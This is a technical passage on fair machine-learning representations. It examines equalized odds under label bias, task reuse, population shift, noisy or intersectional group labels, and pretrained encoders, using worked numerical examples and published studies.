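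On the census income data, directly penalizing the differences within both labels left the average scores of men and women 0.4 points apart among people with high incomes and 0.3 points apart among everyone else. With the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty, the differences were 4.4 and 2.8 points. But the label-based penalty left a parity gap of 5.8 points, compared with 0.8 for the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty, which targets parity.

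Unstable training, coarse searches and the lack of gradient balancing are the likely reasons adversaries do so badly near zero in Xu's experiments. The objective doesn't explain it, because *FR-Train* targets the same quantity as the plug-in penalty, yet at the strict limit it was no better than the adversary that isn't given the label. Better engineering could reduce these three practical disadvantages of adversaries.

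Differences between metrics can be as large as differences between methods. Suppose a classifier has true-positive rates of 80% in group A and 78% in group B, and false-positive rates of 30% and 20%. The base rates are 60% in group A and 30% in group B.

| Source | Measure | Value for this classifier | Does it measure equalized odds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Difference in true-positive rates | 0.02 | No, only equal opportunity |
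| Xu | Average of the two error-rate differences | 0.06 | Yes |
| Cruz and Hardt | Larger of the two differences | 0.10 | Yes |
| Kurian and colleagues | One minus the average ratio of rates | 0.18 | Yes, on a different scale |
| Gupta and colleagues | Parity gap | 0.23 | No |
| Matsui Smola and Smola | Parity gap plus the larger difference | 0.33 | Only in combination with parity |

Even results on the same dataset may not be comparable. Xu's version of Adult has 16 input dimensions, and Liu and colleagues' version has 101. Ordinary networks reached 79.0% accuracy on the first and 85.6% on the second, while always guessing a low income is right about 76% of the time. On Xu's version, a fairness method can lose only about 3 percentage points before it does no better than that guess, which may be why fairness methods seem to lose so little accuracy there.

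## When a fair representation stops being fair in use

The experiments above test models on people from the same dataset as the training data, with the same label and groups. Deployment rarely matches these conditions. The label may have been a poor measure from the start, someone may reuse the encoder's codes for another task, applicants may differ from the people in the training data, or the group labels may be wrong or too coarse.

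### A label that measures the wrong thing

Equalized odds treats the recorded label as correct, so if the label understates one group's need or merit, a representation can have zero conditional leakage and still be unfair.

US health systems use a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programs that give extra help to people with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, compared its scores with the later health and costs of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The algorithm predicted medical costs without using race, and by that standard it looked fair. In the top 5% of scores, costs in the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, where patients qualified automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Care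 for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost understated Black patients' needs.

Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a correction by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Training a new model on a better label had a smaller effect. Among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, 14.1% were Black when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions.

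The study measured whether a score meant the same thing in both groups, not equalized odds, but the same problem affects equalized odds. Suppose 90% of sick patients in group A have high costs, compared with 60% in group B. A program selects 80% of high-cost patients and 20% of low-cost patients, whatever their group or health. Measured against cost, the equalized odds gap is zero. Among sick patients, however, the program selects

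- group A: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%
- group B: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%.

The gap of 0.18 is the difference between the groups in the share of sick patients with high costs (0.3) multiplied by the model's TPR − FPR (0.6). A perfect predictor of cost would have a TPR − FPR of 1 and a gap of 0.30, so making the model better at predicting cost makes the unfairness worse.

A developer can detect this problem by checking whether groups with the same score differ on a second measure of the same need. Examining the label more closely won't reveal it. The remedy is a better label. Working with the algorithm's manufacturer, Obermeyer and colleagues kept the inputs and training process but replaced cost with an index that combined health and cost. In a national dataset of 3.7 million patients, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The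 new label cut this excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%, without any fairness penalty.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, studied biased labels on five tabular and two medical imaging datasets. In the training and validation data only, they changed positive labels to negative for part of the disadvantaged group, removed members of that group, and varied how well the other features predicted group membership. Underrepresentation did less harm than researchers usually assume, while biased labels combined with proxies could do far more harm. This makes sense because a model can learn to give one group lower scores only if it can recognize the group.

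Removing information about the group with a penalty on I(Z;S|Y) does not solve the problem, because the penalty also uses the biased label. Suppose the equal-error encoder is applied to 1,000 borrowers in each group, and the lender wrongly records 60 of group B's 300 repayers as defaulters. The encoder gives 48 of these 60 people a code that leads to approval. Group B now has 760 recorded defaulters, of whom the lender approves 188, or 24.7%, compared with 20% in group A. The encoder is fair by the true labels, but an audit using the recorded labels would find a gap of 0.047. Training the encoder to close that gap would make its error rates unequal under the true labels.

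### A new task

Conditional leakage for one label is a poor guide to leakage for another. For example, a lender's encoder might give Z = 1 to everyone who will repay and Z = 0 to everyone else, and an insurer might later use the same codes to find people who will make no claim.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repays, makes no claim | 80 | 40 |
| Repays, makes a claim | 40 | 20 |
| Defaults, makes no claim | 20 | 35 |
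| Defaults, makes a claim | 60 | 105 |

The representation is perfect for the lender. It is still useful to the insurer because two thirds of repayers make no claim, compared with a quarter of defaulters. The insurer's most accurate rule is to accept everyone with Z = 1. This rule accepts 80% of group A (80 of 100) and 53% of group B (40 of 75) among people who make no claim. Among people who make a claim, it accepts 40% of group A and 16% of group B. The equalized odds gap is 0.27. The conditional leakage is 0.038 nats for claims but zero for repayment.

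The gap arises because the two groups have different base rates of repayment. Among people who make no claim, a larger share repay in group A than in group B. The insurer did not intend to discriminate, and the relationship between claims and repayment is the same in both groups.

The encoder could add a second bit that records whether the person will make a claim. The insurer could then predict claims perfectly, with no gap. However, an insurer that wanted to favor group A could predict from the first bit alone, which would bring back the gap of 0.27.

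Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that this conflict is general. If two different tasks share a population and at least one has unequal base rates across groups, no representation can allow perfect predictions for both tasks while guaranteeing that every classifier built on it satisfies equalized odds for both.

The proof uses the fact that a representation that allows perfect predictions reveals both labels. Equalized odds for repayment then requires the share of people without claims to be equal across groups, both among repayers and among defaulters. Equalized odds for claims requires the share of repayers to be equal across groups, both among people with claims and among people without. Together, these conditions fix the proportions between all four rows of the table, so each row must make up the same share of both groups,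 and the base rates for each task must be equal across groups. In the example, the conditions for repayment hold (two thirds and one quarter in both groups), but the conditions for claims do not.

The theorem needs an exception, which its proof does not cover, for cases where the second label is the reverse of the first, such as default instead of repayment. A single representation can then give perfect and fair predictions for both tasks, whatever the base rates.

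Lechner and colleagues call the search for representations that are fair for many tasks "basically a futile effort", but their theorem applies only when a representation must allow perfect accuracy on both tasks and protect against users who want to discriminate. They distinguish such users from those who care only about accuracy, and an insurer of the second kind treats both groups fairly with the two-bit code. The theorem also gives no minimum gap for predictions that are only reasonably accurate. Matsui Smola and Smola list the best choice of features for a family of tasks as an open problem.

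A bank can still safely train new classifiers or change its threshold as long as the label and population stay the same. Luo and colleagues' parity guarantee also covers new tasks in the same population. Equal base rates also help. *Fair Representation* (2021) gives conditions under which a representation satisfies seven group fairness criteria at once, though only approximately unless base rates are equal.

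For any other task, the developer should collect labels for the new outcome and repeat the audit before anyone uses the codes. If the gap is too large, the developer can train a separate encoder for the task or, if group membership is known at decision time, adjust the new classifier's thresholds.

### A changed population

If only the base rates change, the distribution of codes within each group and label, p(z|s,y), stays the same, so every classifier on Z keeps each group's true- and false-positive rates. The table shows group B under the equal-error encoder. With this encoder, group A has a true-positive rate of 80%, a false-positive rate of 20% and an approval rate of 56%.

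| | Original population | Fewer people repay | Repayers have different features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 300 | 150 | 300 |
| Repaid, and the lender approves | 240 | 120 | 210 |
| Defaulted | 700 | 850 | 700 |
| Defaulted, and the lender approves | 140 | 170 | 140 |
| True-positive rate | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Equalized odds gap | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Parity gap | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

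In the middle column, group B's base rate falls from 30% to 15%. The parity gap grows, but equalized odds still holds.

The last column shows a change within a label class. Suppose the encoder gives Z = 1 to 90% of salaried repayers and 50% of self-employed repayers. If 75% of group B's repayers are salaried, its true-positive rate is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 80%. If the salaried share falls to 50%, the rate falls to 70%.

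The same change in both groups can also cause a gap. Suppose group A's original true-positive rate of 80% came from rates of 85% among salaried repayers and 65% among self-employed repayers, with the same 75–25 mix. After both groups move to an even mix, the true-positive rate is 75% in group A and 70% in the other group.

There is a simple limit on the damage. If the distribution of codes within a label class moves by a total variation distance of t_A in group A and t_B in group B, then for any classifier on Z

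new gap in the class ≤ old gap + t_A + t_B.

In the last column of the table, t_A is zero and t_B is 0.10 for repayers, so the gap is as large as the limit allows.

A recession usually does more than lower base rates. Suppose the same people apply as in the original population, but 20% of those who would have repaid now default, chosen at random in both groups. These new defaulters still have the codes of repayers. In group A, the lender approves 176 of 520 defaulters, or 33.8%. In group B, it approves 188 of 760, or 24.7%. The gap rises from zero to 0.09, even though the same share of repayers defaulted in both groups. Group A's false-positive rate rises more because former repayers make up a larger share of its defaulters.

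For any rule that doesn't give everyone the same decision, Lechner and colleagues construct a new population in which the rule accepts everyone in one group and rejects everyone in the other, so the parity gap is 1. They prove a similar result for equalized odds when the new population's labels follow a fixed rule. These cases are extreme, but they rule out a guarantee that covers every possible population.

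One of their practical examples is less convincing. They describe an encoder trained on 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, which a bank branch then uses for 80 and 37 applicants from those groups. But parity and equalized odds both compare within-group rates, so a change in group sizes alone affects neither. The problem would be that the branch's applicants differ from the training population in other ways.

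Labels often arrive late, since a lender may wait years to learn who repaid, but the developer can monitor the codes in the meantime. If only base rates have changed, each group's new distribution of codes must be a mixture of its old distributions for repayers and defaulters. With three or more codes, most other distributions don't fit this pattern, so a poor fit is an early warning that something else has changed. A good fit is only weak evidence that nothing else has. In the recession example, the distribution of codes doesn't change at all, and the gap shows up only in new labels. The lender should repeat the audit as recent outcomes come in, and retrain the encoder on recent data if the encoder fails.

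### Missing or inaccurate group labels

Many organizations don't record race or other sensitive attributes, and instead predict them from names or addresses. The equalized odds gap measured between predicted groups can be much smaller than the gap between the actual groups.

| Neighborhood | Share of repayers in group A | Predicted group | Lender's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | A | Approves |
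| 2 | 55% | A | Refuses |
| 3 | 45% | B | Approves |
| 4 | 5% | B | Refuses |

The lender approves half of the repayers in each predicted group, so the measured difference is zero. But it approves 70% of the repayers who are actually in group A and 30% of those in group B. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves the general result for demographic parity, that a decision independent of the most likely group given X may still depend on the true group.

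Probabilities work better than predicted groups here. If the auditor counts each repayer in neighborhood 2 as 0.55 of a person in group A and 0.45 of a person in group B, and weights repayers in the other neighborhoods by their own probabilities, the auditor gets the correct 70% and 30%. This works only if the probabilities are accurate for repayers and defaulters separately, and the decision depends on the group only through the neighborhood.

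Random recording errors are less harmful. Suppose that within a label class the errors are unrelated to the lender's decision. If a share a of the people recorded as group A really belong to it, and a share b of those recorded as group B also belong to group A, then

measured difference = (a − b) × true difference.

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, a true difference of 0.10 appears as 0.06. An auditor who knows the error rates can correct it by dividing by a − b = 0.6. A penalty based on the recorded labels also has the right target, because zero leakage about the recorded group implies zero leakage about the true one as long as a and b differ.

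*Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) summarizes results showing that post-processing with inaccurate proxy group labels still reduces the true equalized odds gap under certain independence conditions. Other work it summarizes gives upper limits on the true gap, which an auditor can calculate from the proxy's error rate and the model's results for the predicted groups. Both approaches need some information about the proxy's errors, so an organization should collect the true attribute from at least a sample of people.

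### Groups defined by several attributes

An encoder can be fair for each sensitive attribute separately but unfair for their combinations. Suppose four groups have the same number of people who repay their loans, and the true-positive rate is 90% for white women and nonwhite men but 70% for white men and nonwhite women. The rate is then 80% for women, men, white people and nonwhite people, even though there is a gap of 20 percentage points between the four groups.

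Monnier and colleagues address this in *MIFair* by treating all the sensitive attributes as one variable with a value for every combination. By the chain rule, for two attributes S₁ and S₂,

I(Z;S₁,S₂|Y) = I(Z;S₁|Y) + I(Z;S₂|S₁,Y).

Penalizing the left-hand side therefore limits leakage about each attribute and each combination of attributes. *MIFair* applies such a penalty to predictions, so it protects only the classifier being trained. Its experiments test demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal overall accuracy, but not equalized odds.

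The number of combinations grows quickly as sensitive attributes are added. On Adult, Monnier and colleagues use race, sex and relationship status, each with two values, which gives eight groups, or 16 combinations of group and label. Their estimator counts people in each batch, so every group has to appear in every batch. CelebA has hundreds of times as many women without the label "chubby" as with it. If a combination of group and label makes up one in 1,200 photographs, about 81% of batches of 256 contain no example of it.

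Small groups also weaken the guarantee. The table uses the earlier bound for several groups. It assumes 4,000 repayers (half of the population), a conditional leakage of 0.001 nats about the combined attributes, and true-positive rates near 80%.

| Groups compared among repayers | Largest gap the leakage allows | 95% margin on the measured difference |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of 2,000 | 0.06 | ±0.025 |
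| Two of eight groups of 500 | 0.13 | ±0.050 |
| A group of 40 and a group of 1,200 | 0.32 | ±0.126 |

In the last row, the bound is too loose to be useful, and the measurement is too imprecise to use instead. As *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) points out, equalized odds divides the sample by both group and label, while parity divides it only by group. Having more groups also makes the leakage estimate worse. In a batch of 256, the plug-in estimator's upward bias rises from about 0.004 nats for two groups to 0.027 for eight.

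Drawing a fixed number of people from each combination stabilizes training but doesn't add anyone to the audit. Ceccon and colleagues' results suggest that new data from a small group may be more useful for measurement than for training. If some combinations remain too small, the auditor should report them as untested. Merging them with larger groups would make the numbers look better but could hide the gap.

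### Pretrained encoders

Developers increasingly start with a large pretrained network and train only small additions to it. *FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) does this with a vision transformer, a neural network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. It leaves the original network unchanged and adds two sets of small trainable layers, called adapters. One produces features for the task, and the other produces features that predict the sensitive attribute. *FairNVT* limits the length of the sensitive feature vector, adds Gaussian noise to it, joins it to the task features, and passes the result to the task classifier.

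Training also penalizes similarity between the two sets of features, dependence between the task features and the sensitive attribute, and the parity gap. None of these penalties conditions on the label. Tang and colleagues chose a parity penalty because they considered an equalized odds penalty more complex and potentially less stable.

The method still reduced the equalized odds gap in all four experiments. Tang and colleagues average the two error-rate differences, but they also report the true-positive difference, so readers can calculate the larger of the two.

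| Task and sensitive attribute | Accuracy, ordinary adapter | Accuracy, *FairNVT* | Gap, ordinary adapter | Gap, *FairNVT* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, gender | 89.6% | 93.1% | 0.069 | 0.043 |
| Big nose, age | 81.2% | 83.4% | 0.264 | 0.173 |
| Wavy hair, gender | 84.4% | 87.8% | 0.370 | 0.236 |
| Gender, age | 97.3% | 97.7% | 0.049 | 0.012 |

The noise is probably not what reduced the gap. A simpler version with one adapter and the parity penalty had gaps of 0.017 for smiling and 0.116 for big noses, both smaller than the full method's, but its accuracy was 1.7 and 2.7 percentage points lower. The full method's additional components seem to have improved accuracy more than equalized odds.

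The noise limits leakage through the sensitive features. If their length is at most C and the noise has a standard deviation of σC in each dimension, one noisy copy can add at most 1/(2σ²) nats of conditional leakage, by the Gaussian bound from the section on estimation. For σ = 10, this is 0.005 nats. But each new copy for the same person raises the limit by the same amount, so 50 copies could add up to 0.25 nats. In Tang and colleagues' experiment on smiling, an attacker predicted gender from the combined code with a balanced accuracy of 51.7%. When the code contained the average of 50 noisy copies, the accuracy rose to 92.3%. A developer should therefore draw the noise once per person and store the result.

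No such limit applies to the task features, which contain no noise. An attacker given only these features predicted gender with a balanced accuracy of 68.6%. The combined code contains the same features, so an attacker could match that accuracy on the code by ignoring the rest. The reported 51.7% therefore reflects a weak attacker. Attackers with up to ten hidden layers did no better, so a larger network is not necessarily a stronger test.

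Differences in how often men and women smile can't explain all of this leakage. Gender can be predicted from the task features with a balanced accuracy of 68.6%, so some classifier on those features has a parity gap of at least 0.37. If the features had no conditional leakage, meaning that they revealed nothing about gender among people with the same label, this gap could not exceed the difference between men's and women's smiling rates. *FairNVT*'s predictions have a parity gap of 0.09 and are wrong for 7% of photographs, so the smiling rates can differ by at most about 0.25. The gap of 0.37 is larger than that, so the task features must have conditional leakage.

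Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to separate task information from sensitive information completely, and that the task features may not be safe to reuse for other tasks. Before releasing codes from a pretrained network, a developer could add a penalty on I(Z;S|Y) for the combined code, and should try to predict the sensitive attribute from the task features separately within each label.
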